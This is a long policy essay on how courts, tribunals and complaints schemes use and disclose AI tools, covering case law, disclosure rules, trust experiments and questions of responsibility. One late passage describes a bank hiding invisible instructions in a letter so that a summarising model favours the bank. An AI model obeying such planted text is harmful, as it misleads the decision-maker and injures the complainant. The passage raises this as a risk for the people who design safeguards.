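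In *LaPaglia v Valve*, a customer of the video game company Valve lost an arbitration and asked a federal court in California in April 2025 to set aside the award, alleging that the arbitrator had handed the decision to ChatGPT. He cited the arbitrator's remark about using ChatGPT for another piece of writing, a trip that gave the arbitrator a reason to finish quickly, and statements in the award that he said had no basis in the evidence. Each of these allegations has an innocent explanation. American courts can set aside an award if an arbitrator "exceeded their powers", but they do not normally do so for mistakes of fact or law. An award with AI-generated errors could therefore stand unless the customer proved that the arbitrator had delegated the decision itself.

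The Home Office's asylum tools have received a much fuller legal analysis, though not from a court. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* is an opinion that three barristers wrote for Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, in February 2026. It examines the interview-summary and policy-search tools that the department piloted in 2024.

The barristers think that, on their understanding of how caseworkers use the tools, the Home Office has neither delegated its power nor fettered its discretion. Their main concern is that caseworkers may rely on a summary that leaves out something relevant. "No issue would arise" if the caseworker properly considered all the original material, but it is not enough for the software to have processed a fact that the caseworker never considered. The same reasoning would apply to the letter on page 41 of the bank file.

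The barristers also argue that the Home Office has a heightened *Tameside* duty because asylum decisions can expose people to torture or death. They say the department should therefore measure how often each tool is wrong, test its effect on the quality of decisions, check for bias, consider alternatives that don't use AI, and keep monitoring the tools after introducing them. They conclude that asylum seekers probably have a right to know about the tools and see the summaries, and that keeping them uninformed is likely to be unlawful.

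The opinion infers a significant risk of decisions based on factual mistakes from the 9% of summaries that were faulty in the pilot. This evidence is weaker than it appears because specialists removed the faulty summaries before any caseworker saw them. The risk in ordinary use depends on whether the department continues to check every summary and how many faults the specialists missed.

The opinion also finds no clear guidance that caseworkers must read all the original material. But it quotes a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, which says the tool does not remove the requirement to review the full transcript. If caseworkers follow that requirement, much of the case against the summaries no longer applies. The time staff saved in the pilot is some reason to doubt that they all do, but it does not prove that anyone left part of a transcript unread.

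The department has gone ahead with both tools. According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the policy search was in full use by July 2025 and the summary tool followed in April 2026, presumably after the minister's answer of 20 April.

Open Rights Group also reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook, guidance published in February 2025. The department's explanation referred to the pilots, which predated the guidance, but both full launches came after it. Not following the Playbook does not by itself make the tools unlawful, since the barristers think it unlikely that public bodies have a legal duty to follow it as a whole.

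The opinion is not binding, and it was written for a group that campaigns on the issue. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports the group's view that it "opens the way to legal challenges" by asylum applicants. An applicant who brought a challenge would have to show what the summary left out and that the caseworker did not find it in the transcript. That would be difficult without a copy of the summary and some record of which pages the caseworker opened.

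## What decision-makers must record and disclose

The bank customer can challenge a gap in the AI summary of her file only if she knows there was a summary and can find out what it contained. That depends on what the scheme writes down and who may read it. People use "disclosure" for several documents that differ in what they record and who may read them.

### Statement, note and log

A general statement, usually on a body's website, describes how the body uses AI across its work. A case-level note is a passage in a decision that tells the parties what AI did in their case. Both count as disclosure of assistance, which means telling the parties or the public that a body used AI to prepare a decision and what it used the AI for. An internal log is the body's record of what the AI produced, who saw it and what they changed, and the body may never publish it.

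| | General statement | Case-level note | Internal log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Anyone | The parties, and the public if the body publishes its decisions | Staff and auditors; a party usually needs a court order or an information request |
| What it lets a party challenge | The policy, or a use of AI that the statement rules out | The use of AI in this case | A particular error or omission, and the failure to correct it |
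| What it leaves out | Whether AI played any part in this complaint | Usually, the text that the AI produced | What the decision-maker thought, and any AI used outside the body's own system |

In the bank complaint, the customer might learn from a general statement that software summarises files for investigators, and from a note that it summarised hers. The log would help her most, because only the log would contain the summary itself, and she would see at once that it does not mention her frozen account. However, she is less likely to get the log than the statement or the note.

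### What general statements promise

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews federal government decisions on matters such as migration and child support, last updated its AI statement in June 2026. The Tribunal says it "does not, and has no intention of, utilising AI services" for its reviews, and that it does not use AI for operational decisions. Staff are trying out Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but the statement does not say whether they may use it on case files. The Tribunal was still developing an internal register of AI uses, due by 1 December 2026.

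A stricter rule supports the tribunal's promise about its reviews. According to a speech by the tribunal's president, Kyrou (2026), the code of conduct for its non-judicial members forbids them to use generative AI for guidance on an outcome, for any part of their reasons, or for feedback on reasons they have written. They also may not enter case data into a generative AI application, but they may use one for general research if they check the results.

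At another Australian body, the Professional Services Review (2025), experienced doctors judge the conduct of other practitioners. Its statement describes these decisions as "not appropriate for AI or automated decision making" and limits the body's use of AI to internal communications.

Two Canadian tribunals have made similar but shorter promises. The Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal's *Practice Note* states that members "will not use AI to make decisions", which would allow a member to read an AI summary and then decide alone. The Canada Industrial Relations Board's *Policy Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Board* (2026) also promises that each decision reflects the members' own evaluation of the evidentiary record, which would not be true if a member had read only a summary.

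Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess an automated system's likely impact and publish the result. It covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. A published assessment describes the system in general, so a person cannot learn from it what happened to their own file.

Some public bodies resist disclosing even general facts about their use of AI. Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research and development, noticed that letters rejecting claims for the relief were suspiciously alike. In December 2023 he asked HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, about its use of language models. HMRC withheld the information, arguing that releasing it could harm tax collection, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). It also refused to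 confirm or deny that it used AI, and the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, supported the refusal.

In 2025 a tribunal ordered HMRC to disclose whether it had used AI in rejecting claims and, if so, when. Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* reports that the tribunal found the public interest in transparency outweighed HMRC's objections. Elsbury, who had asked for the information, had waited well over a year for an answer. Because that answer would cover only HMRC's general practice, it would still not show any claimant what software had written about their claim. Freedom of information law may also not cover a scheme whose authority comes from contracts.

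### England and Wales: no general duty to describe the preparation

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, issued in October 2025, applies to judges in courts and tribunals and their support staff, but not to ombudsmen. It states that judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. It lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI and advises against using AI for legal research or analysis. It requires judges always to "read the underlying documents".

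These two rules make sense together because a gap in the summary does little harm if the judge has read every letter, and the parties then have less need to know about the summary. Judges have also never had to list the memos their assistants wrote for them. But the parties are protected only if each judge follows the reading rule, and nobody checks. A party who doesn't know there was a summary has no reason to ask whether the judge read anything else, and the guidance does not require a log of what the judge read.

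Christopher McNall, a tax judge, chose to disclose more in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), an early example of a published English tribunal decision with a note on the judge's use of AI. He had to decide which documents HMRC must hand over in eleven linked appeals, with about £15 million at stake. In eight paragraphs at the end, he explained that he had used AI "principally" to summarise the documents, had treated the summaries as a first draft, and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He said he had not used it for legal research, and described the judgment he applied, including the weighing of the arguments, as "entirely mine".

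McNall called it the first decision in which he had used AI. He said he started with this one because both sides had put their whole case in writing, there was no live evidence, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. The bank complaint is less suitable because the ombudsman may have to decide whether to believe the customer's account of a phone call.

His note is better than the guidance required, and the decision also lists the five submissions he considered, so each side could check that he had answered its points. But the parties did not see the summaries or learn what he had corrected, and the word "principally" does not rule out other uses. His accuracy check could also have missed something the summaries left out. That risk was small in this case because barristers represented both sides and could spot an unanswered argument, but it would be larger for the bank customer,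 who has no lawyer.

McNall also cited a test from the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from his tribunal. Under this test, a fair reading of the decision must make clear that "the judge has brought their own independent judgment to bear". The test relies on the text of the decision, so it will work less well as models get better at writing reasons that sound like a judge's own.

### Brazil: a compulsory log and an optional note

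The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) sets AI rules for Brazil's courts. When a judge uses generative AI to help write a decision, the judge may mention this in the text "a critério do magistrado" (at the judge's discretion), but the court's internal system must record the use automatically in every case. In *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?*, Menna Barreto (2026) argues emphatically that judges are not obliged to disclose AI use in a decision.

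Brazilian courts must explain in plain language that their services use AI and that a person makes the final decision, for instance through notices in their online systems. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the courts' administration, must also publish a list of the AI tools the courts use, with a risk rating for each, and review it at least once a year. A litigant can therefore find out that a court has a summarising tool, but not whether the judge used it on their case.

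The compulsory log also has weaknesses. Its stated purposes are statistics, monitoring and possible audit, and the articles that create it give the parties no right to see the entry for their own case. The log must show that the court used AI, but not what the AI wrote. To protect privacy, the systems that courts buy must also offer the option to delete the history of questions and instructions, or not to keep it at all. An auditor could therefore find a label showing that AI helped with a decision but have no way to learn what it contributed.

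The resolution requires more detailed records for high-risk tools, including automatic logs of how the system operates where technically possible. Tools are high-risk if they weigh evidence or reach conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. Tools that sort cases, summarise documents or find relevant precedents are low-risk as long as a person supervises them. In the bank complaint, the tools that left out the frozen account and showed five rejections out of 40 decisions were of this low-risk kind. Preparatory tasks for high-risk work are also low-risk, and the EU's AI Act makes a similar exception for them.

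Three other rules would be worth copying. Courts must report incidents that harm their service to a national committee within 72 hours of discovering them. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders can see audit and monitoring reports, so they might notice a pattern of errors that no single litigant could detect. Judges can buy their own AI subscriptions if their court offers no suitable tool, but they must report their use to the court. This covers use that an automatic log cannot record because it happens on another system.

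### Colombia: why an admission is not enough

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined the work of a judge who had been unusually open about using ChatGPT. A mother had asked a court to exempt her autistic son from charges for his therapy. In January 2023 the judge confirmed an earlier ruling in her favour and included in the judgment four questions he had put to ChatGPT, along with its answers. One question was whether claims of this kind should succeed. He added that he had checked the information.

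The Constitutional Court held that this was not transparent enough. When it tried ChatGPT, the answers varied depending on whether the user claimed to be a judge, claimed to be a student or gave no information. Printing the questions without that context therefore gave readers an incomplete record. One answer also gave the wrong law as the source of the exemption. The mistake went into the judgment even though the judge had disclosed the answer and vouched for it, but the Court could easily find it because he had printed the answer in full.

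The decision remained valid because the Court concluded that the judge had identified the rules and relevant precedent and reached his own conclusion before he turned to ChatGPT. The Court relied on the order of the steps in the judgment and on a statement it took from the judge. A judgment may not present the steps in the order the judge took them, so a timestamped log would have been stronger evidence.

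The Court then set six conditions for transparency. Judges who use AI must:

- tell the parties during the case
- explain why they are competent to use the tool
- describe how it works and what its limits are
- set out any reasoning about its use clearly and completely
- reveal the data they used and its place in the decision
- explain why AI was necessary and suitable

The purpose, in the Court's words, is to give people full knowledge of the use of AI and an effective possibility of contesting it. The Court also ordered the Higher Council of the Judiciary to issue guidance for all courts, which the council did in *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024).

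Telling the parties during the case is the most useful of these conditions, because a party who first learns about a summary from the final decision can only appeal. Some of the other conditions could produce long notes that nobody reads. A judge's training and the way a tool works hardly change between cases, so one general statement could cover both, and the note could be limited to the facts of the individual case. The Court complained that the ChatGPT passages had added unnecessary argument to the judgment.

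### What tribunals require of the parties

In August 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal (2026) issued a practice direction that is much more specific than the tribunal's statement about its own AI use. Parties and witnesses must disclose AI use if, for example, a tool summarised or analysed information on which a witness relies. The disclosure must appear at or near the start of the document, name the tool, and state where they used it and how they checked the output. They may not rely only on the tool to check its own output. If they break these rules, the tribunal may give the material less weight or ignore it.

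The direction does not apply to AI used in the tribunal's internal administration. It provides that the tribunal's failure to comply "does not affect the validity of anything done". Under these rules, a witness who worked from an AI summary has to disclose it, but a registry that used AI to sort the same witness's documents would not have to disclose that.

There are reasons to treat parties and members differently. Parties want to win and may be tempted to improve their evidence, while members have no stake in the result and, at the Administrative Review Tribunal, may not use AI for outcomes or reasons. But the tribunal justifies disclosure partly as a way to stop people "being misled about how evidence was prepared". A body that summarises a complaint with AI is, in effect, also preparing evidence for the person who decides. The customer can't know how the body did this unless it tells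 her.

Requirements vary between courts. According to Kyrou, the Supreme Court of New South Wales requires a witness's affidavit to state that generative AI did not generate its content, whereas the Federal Court of Australia requires disclosure only for certain uses. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary sees no general reason for lawyers in England and Wales to mention AI if they use it responsibly. If a document from someone without a lawyer looks AI-written, it suggests that judges ask what checks that person made. This is sensible because people without lawyers are less able to spot invented cases, but it means they may have to explain more than lawyers do, despite having less help.

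### The arguments over case-level notes

The main argument for a note about AI use in each decision is that people cannot object to something they do not know about. The Argentine judge's use of a chatbot was discovered because he forgot to delete a line, and Elsbury acted because the letters looked alike. A complainant shouldn't have to depend on luck or on being able to recognize AI prose. A note also lets her ask a precise question, such as whether the summary included her letter of a particular date.

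One objection to these notes is that they invite fruitless appeals, and some people who lost will surely blame the software even when the decision-maker read everything. Suppose a scheme adds a note to 10,000 decisions a year and 1,000 people ask to see the AI summary. At ten minutes a request, answering them takes about 167 hours. If the tool drops a grievance in 2% of complaints, about 20 of those people will receive a summary with a gap they could point out, which works out to just over eight hours of staff time per gap. More than 20 would find one if people whose grievance went unanswered were more likely to ask. That much staff time seems justified for a grievance like the frozen account, but perhaps not for a complaint about a rude email.

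A second objection to disclosure is that it reveals how decision-makers deliberate. If an ombudsman asks a model to draft reasons for rejecting a complaint and then changes their mind, the instruction reveals a provisional view that the scheme would normally keep private. Decision-makers who expect the parties to read every instruction may stop testing ideas, or test them on a private account. This is a good reason not to publish the whole log, but a weak one for withholding a summary of the file or a list of past decisions, because these describe the material before the ombudsman rather than the ombudsman's thinking.

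The third objection, that notes turn into boilerplate, is the hardest to answer. If every decision must carry a note, staff will paste in the same sentence, and readers will learn to skip it. A body could require a note only when AI did something that might affect the result, but it would then have to decide which uses qualify. The Administrative Review Tribunal exempts the automatic summaries that search engines display, as long as the party does not materially rely on them. A complaints body could likewise exempt spelling correction but require a note for summaries, issue lists, searches and suggested outcomes. Staff would still miss some uses because, as Kyrou points out, people may not know that a research tool contains AI.

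Whether a note gives useful information is a separate question from whether it makes readers trust a decision more or makes staff more careful.

### Two notes on the bank complaint

Suppose the scheme sends the customer its investigator's assessment with this note at the end:

> AI tools assisted in the preparation of this assessment. A member of staff reviewed all AI outputs and remains responsible for its content.

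Both sentences could be true even if nobody had opened the letter on page 41. The customer learns nothing she could check or dispute. She could ask for more information but would not know what to ask for.

A more useful note might read:

> On 3 March our software summarised the 60 pages in your file. The investigator compared the summary with your covering letter and added your complaint about the frozen account, which the summary had left out. She read your letters and the bank's reply in full, but relied on the summary for the bank statements. The software also found 40 earlier decisions on similar frauds, of which 25 upheld the complaint and 15 rejected it. It showed her five of these, all rejections. The software did not suggest an outcome. We attach the summary and the list of 40 decisions. Please tell us by 2 April if anything important is missing.

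This note shows the customer which documents the investigator did and did not read. If something in the bank statements matters, the customer knows to point it out. She can also ask why the investigator saw only rejections. The customer receives the note with the assessment, so the scheme can correct a mistake before an ombudsman makes the final decision.

It omits the name and version of the software and how it works, which belong in the general statement. It also leaves out what the investigator thought of the complaint before she wrote her assessment, so it does not expose her deliberation.

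The software could fill in the date, the number of pages and the search results from the log. The investigator would add what she corrected and what she read. At three minutes per complaint, this would take 500 hours a year for 10,000 complaints, roughly a third of one person's working time. Some of that time would be useful anyway, because the investigator has to compare the summary with the letter before she can truthfully record that she did.

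The only evidence that the investigator read the letters in full is her own statement. A log of the pages she opened could show that she missed some, though it could not prove that she read the ones she opened. The log should also keep the exact instruction given to the AI, the software version, the AI's original summary and the edited version. If it keeps only the edited version, nobody can later tell whether the AI or the investigator left something out.

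Original files can also contain text that people cannot see on the page but software can read. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges about this "white text". A dishonest bank could hide an instruction in its reply for the model to describe the on-screen warning as clear. The investigator would see an ordinary letter and a summary that favoured the bank. Nobody could trace the cause later unless the scheme had kept both the original electronic file and the model's summary.

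## What disclosure does to trust, care and responsibility

If the scheme tells the bank customer that AI summarised her file, that could change how far she trusts the decision, how carefully staff check the summary, and who is responsible if the summary left something out. Researchers have run many experiments on trust and fewer on care, and the work on responsibility is mostly argument rather than experiment. Nearly all the trust experiments used invented cases, so someone actually waiting for £9,000 may react differently from the participants.

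### How people react to AI in a tribunal

The experiments closest to the bank complaint concern benefit appeals. Sargeant describes how Tomlinson and others (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Quick Wins*, randomly gave people in the UK one of two accounts of an appeal, either the ordinary process or the same process with some help from AI. In the first experiment, with 1,186 people, the AI summarised the bundle, the set of documents the judge receives. In the second, with 1,242 people, it recorded and summarised the hearing.

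| | Ordinary process | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI summarises the bundle** | | |
| Strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Agreed that the process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| **AI summarises the hearing** | | |
| Agreed that the judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |
| Agreed that the process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |

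Oddly, 57.9% thought the ordinary process fair in one experiment and only 23.3% did in the other. The percentages may count different answers, such as "agree" in one case and "strongly agree" in the other, so we can't safely conclude that bundle summaries do more damage than hearing summaries. The comparison within each row is sound, and ratings fell on every topic the researchers asked about, including dignity and privacy. Many participants saw the AI as a shortcut a judge shouldn't take. Some suspected the government would use it to manipulate the result.

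*Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025), an American study, found a much smaller loss. It asked 1,800 people about a judge setting bail or passing sentence. On a five-point scale, fairness ratings averaged 3.44 when the judge relied on expertise alone, 3.35 when the judge also consulted an AI tool and 3.21 when the judge relied entirely on the tool.

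The questions may explain why these differences are so small. The fairness score combined one question about this judge with three about judges in general, and a single story can hardly change what people think of judges in general. Participants also picked words that fitted the story, such as "honesty" or "biased". The score for this task, positive words minus negative ones, fell from 7.2 to 5.6 and then to 1.4.

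Black participants gave higher fairness and legitimacy ratings than white participants, on average across all the stories, including the one without AI. Fine and colleagues suggest that people who have suffered from biased judges may be more open to AI, but the effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly by race.

A survey of 2,246 people in Kenya found no loss of legitimacy when a court used a computer program for legal research instead of a person. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* (Flanagan and colleagues, 2025) asked participants whether court decisions in four short cases were legitimate. In one case, a man rode a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, despite a rule banning such taxis from malls. The court reached its decision "guided by legal research" from either a legal researcher or a special computer program. Legitimacy averaged 3.51 out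 of 5 with the researcher and 3.49 with the program. Participants did distinguish between decisions, rating those that followed a rule's purpose higher than those that followed its wording (3.59 against 3.40).

People who disclose that they used AI in their work are trusted less than those who do not. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports this result in all 13 of its experiments, which covered people such as professors, analysts and managers. Students' trust in a professor dropped by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust still fell when people added that a human had reviewed the output, and it fell further when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

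### What a human check restores

A study of social care shows which worries a human check can remove. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 1,102 carers in England. The carers read about Alex, who had mobility problems and spent an hour with a social worker discussing what help to give. The social worker either typed notes by hand, used an AI summary after checking and correcting it, or used the summary unchecked. The figures below are the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

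| The process... | Notes by hand | Checked AI summary | Unchecked AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| provided enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| dealt with Alex as a person and not merely a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

In all three versions, a human met Alex and made the decision, but this was not enough to reassure people when nobody had checked the summary. Checking it restored their confidence in the information, but only part of their confidence that Alex had counted as a person, and it did even less to ease concerns about privacy. A complaints body that promises human review may therefore resolve concerns about the information without resolving the others.

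*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested how much checking people expect. It ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among black liberals.

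### Why the findings can all be true

The studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons were different. Kenyan participants compared an AI assistant with a human assistant, so the judge had help either way. British participants compared AI help with a description that didn't mention any help, and many probably pictured a judge reading every page. Where an officer has always summarised the files, the Kenyan comparison is a fairer test of an AI summary. Sargeant adds that people in the two countries may also have differed in how much they already trusted their courts.

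It is harder to explain why a human reviewer removed the whole gap in Chen and colleagues' study but left one in the British and American studies. Perhaps a recommendation adds to what the judge has, while a summary can replace reading that people expect the judge to do. That would fit the British remarks about shortcuts, but not the American study, where the AI also gave a recommendation of sorts. *Algorithms in the court* cites earlier research in which the perceived fairness of algorithms depended on the task, so there may be no general answer.

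The workplace studies also compare people who admit to using AI with people who say nothing, who get the benefit of the doubt. A scheme that starts adding notes about AI use to its decisions will be in the same position as the professor, at least until other schemes do it too.

### Trust and the quality of the review

A minimal review reassured people about as well as a careful one, so a scheme can't use trust to judge the quality of its reviews. This is surprising because an earlier study by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people prefer human judges mainly because they expect more accurate results and more thorough consideration. Perhaps people assume the thoroughness they want as soon as a human is mentioned. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a faulty process look legitimate.

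Experience with a tool does not necessarily correct the mistake. Sargeant describes an American study by Hagan in which 15 people used Google's Bard chatbot to respond to an invented eviction notice. Their average trust in Bard rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, and they didn't notice that it had made up legal cases and recommended organisations in the wrong area. The bank customer might likewise find a well-written AI summary of her complaint reassuring, particularly if she has forgotten the paragraph about her frozen account.

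These findings suggest that a scheme may win back trust by saying that a person reviewed the summary, but gains no more by making the review twice as long. Saying nothing about the AI may be better still for its reputation. If, for example, a disclosure note lowered trust by 16 points and exposure by someone else lowered it by 24, silence would lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below two-thirds (16 ÷ 24). The real chance is probably much lower, since complainants can rarely tell from a decision that AI summarised the file. A scheme concerned only with its reputation would therefore keep quiet, which is a good argument for making disclosure a duty.

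A fall in trust can also be useful. If the note makes the customer suspicious enough to compare the summary with her own letter, she will find the missing grievance. The fall is harmful when the summary was complete and distrust leads her to reject a sound decision. Customers' trust should depend on how good the summary is, and they can judge that only if they see it.

The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes a study of public services in which human input made people more willing to accept AI, but the system's cost and accuracy mattered more to them. A scheme that published how often its summaries leave out a grievance would give people information they say they want, but it would first have to measure how often this happens.

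### Whether people check more when they must answer

A signature might make staff more careful, because they know they will have to answer for what they sign. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, the psychologists who studied automation bias in simulated flights, tested something close to this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to account for other things, such as how fast they responded, did not bring the same improvement.

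Most complaints schemes count how many cases each investigator closes. If investigators must explain missed targets every month but rarely have to explain overlooking a letter, they are accountable mainly for speed, and putting their names on decisions does little to change that.

Professional pilots responded less to imposed accountability than the students did. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that it did not significantly change the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against their other instruments, and they made fewer errors. But careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this doesn't prove that the feeling made them careful. Pilots already answer for the safety of everyone on board, so an experimenter's instructions may have added nothing. Similarly, another sentence about responsibility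 could have no effect on an ombudsman whose name has appeared on decisions for ten years.

Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, because they had expected to see it. Similarly, an investigator could write in good faith that she had compared the summary with the customer's letter, when she had done so for most of that day's files but not this one.

People can know that an aid makes mistakes and still overlook the problems it fails to report, even when using it helps them get more work right. In one of the experiments in Skitka's report for NASA, the aid announced 94 of 100 events. The students who used it guessed, on average, that it announced about 81, so they thought it missed about three times as many events as it did. They still overlooked about two in five of the events it failed to announce. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the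 100 events, and those without it to 84.

It may also matter when people learn that they will have to justify a decision. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites experiments in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that accountability can reduce some biases, but considers it unclear how far such findings apply to work with machines. In a Tetlock experiment published in 1983, people read the evidence in a murder case. The evidence they read first influenced them most, unless they knew before they started that they would have to justify their conclusion. Finding out afterwards made no difference. An ombudsman knows that she will sign the decision, but when she opens the summary she may not know that somebody will ask her which documents she read.

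Accountability can also affect the order in which people work. Sargeant describes a study by Liu and Li of courts in Shenzhen, China. In most kinds of civil case there, the judge decides first, a language model drafts the reasons, and the judge revises them. Liu and Li expect this order to last because the judge remains accountable for the result. Deciding first keeps the judge's initial decision free of the model's influence. But because the model drafts reasons for whatever the judge decided, it may hide a mistake that the judge would have noticed while writing them.

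### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) suggests that disclosure can make people behave worse. In the experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in jars they saw only from a distance, with advice from other volunteers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others earned more when the estimates were high. The estimators knew about the incentive for high estimates only in some cases.

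| Advisers earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the advisers' conflict of interest. They may have felt entitled to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned, or they may have raised their figures because they expected the estimators to mark them down. The estimators did mark them down, but by too little, so disclosure made their estimates less accurate.

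An ombudsman's situation differs from these advisers' in two ways. Nobody pays her more for following an AI summary, so she has no reason to exaggerate. The estimators knew the adviser wanted a high figure, so they knew which way to correct the advice, but a customer told that "AI summarised this file" doesn't learn whether the summary favours her or the bank, or what it leaves out.

The feeling that the other person has had fair warning could still carry over. An investigator with forty files to close might reason that the customer has the summary and will write back if it is wrong. The checking would then fall to the customer, who has the least experience of it, and some customers are ill or do not read English well. Nobody appears to have tested whether notes about AI have this effect on complaints staff. The wording might matter. If the note has to list the documents the investigator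 read, she must account for a specific piece of work, which she would not have to do if it only mentioned AI. That is closer to what helped the students in the flight experiment.

### Three meanings of responsibility

People who call an ombudsman responsible for a decision can mean several things. One is that she is answerable, meaning that the law or the scheme's rules require her to give reasons, face a challenge and correct mistakes. Another is that the outcome would have been different if she had acted differently. A third is that she deserves blame for a bad result because she fell short of what anyone could fairly expect, given what she knew and the time she had.

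An ombudsman who reads a file by herself and overlooks a letter on the first page has usually shaped the outcome, must answer for it and deserves blame for it. In other cases, only some of these apply. A new chief ombudsman answers for decisions made before the appointment without having shaped any of them. An investigator who relies on a forged bank letter shapes the outcome, but deserves no blame if nobody could have spotted the forgery.

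Many judges think that trust, care and responsibility stay with the person who signs the decision. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that McNall, the tax judge who disclosed his use of AI summaries, wrote, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material". Sargeant describes interviews by Solovey and others with 12 UK judges, who insisted that they were personally responsible for everything an AI tool produced for them.

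There are good reasons for this view. Only the ombudsman who signs a decision can refuse to sign it, and she can open the file at any time. The customer knows whom to challenge without having to find out how the software works. If an ombudsman could blame the software, she would have less reason to check it. The software can't be held responsible in her place because, as Flanagan and colleagues point out, a robot has no job, promotion or reputation to lose. Disclosure strengthens the argument, because an ombudsman who tells the parties about the summary and invites corrections gives them a chance to catch what she missed.

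### Two objections to relying on the signature

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that provide for such oversight. Ben Green, who ran several of the experiments on risk scores with Chen, argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. In Green's view, the policies then do harm because they make a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt and let the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when the tool fails.

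Green would put the burden on the agency to justify a tool before using it and to produce evidence that staff can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would also have a say in whether to approve the tool. The Home Office's asylum pilot would not have met this standard, because it could not show whether caseworkers notice faults in a summary.

"Mostly unable" goes too far for some kinds of work. The American bail judges and child protection staff did not simply follow their scores, but they had their own information to compare with the scores. Green's argument is more convincing when the reviewer learns about the case from the tool, as an ombudsman does when reading its summary.

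In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame went to the operators. An AI summary that lists a customer's complaints could mislead an ombudsman in the same way, because she may take the list to be complete when it contains only what the model picked out.

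Still, an ombudsman has far more control than the operators had. They had to act within minutes on what their instruments showed, whereas she can still consult the customer's letter in the file the next day. Whether she has a real chance to read it depends on how many other files she must finish by then.

### Who is responsible for the frozen account

Suppose the AI summary leaves out that the bank froze the customer's account for nineteen days. The investigator approves the summary, and the ombudsman signs a decision that deals only with the refund. It ends with a note that AI summarised the file and that the ombudsman remains responsible for the decision.

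The signature keeps the scheme answerable for the decision. The customer can challenge it for ignoring a grievance, and the scheme can't defend itself by saying that the software dropped it. The note helps her work out what went wrong. But the Act that set up the Financial Ombudsman generally protects the service and its staff from claims for damages if they acted in good faith, so the most she could normally expect is a fresh decision. If she never challenges this one, she is left with the consequences of the mistake. In Elish's crumple zone, the operator takes the blame and the system is protected, but here the harm may fall on the customer instead.

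If the summary had been complete, the investigator would probably have asked the bank about the frozen account. The ombudsman would also have found out about the account by reading the covering letter. The tool, the investigator and the ombudsman therefore all shaped the outcome, as did whoever decided that staff should work from summaries, and a signature doesn't change that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that risk scores have a modest effect on average, but this doesn't help to establish what happened in this case, where the omission determined the outcome of the second grievance.

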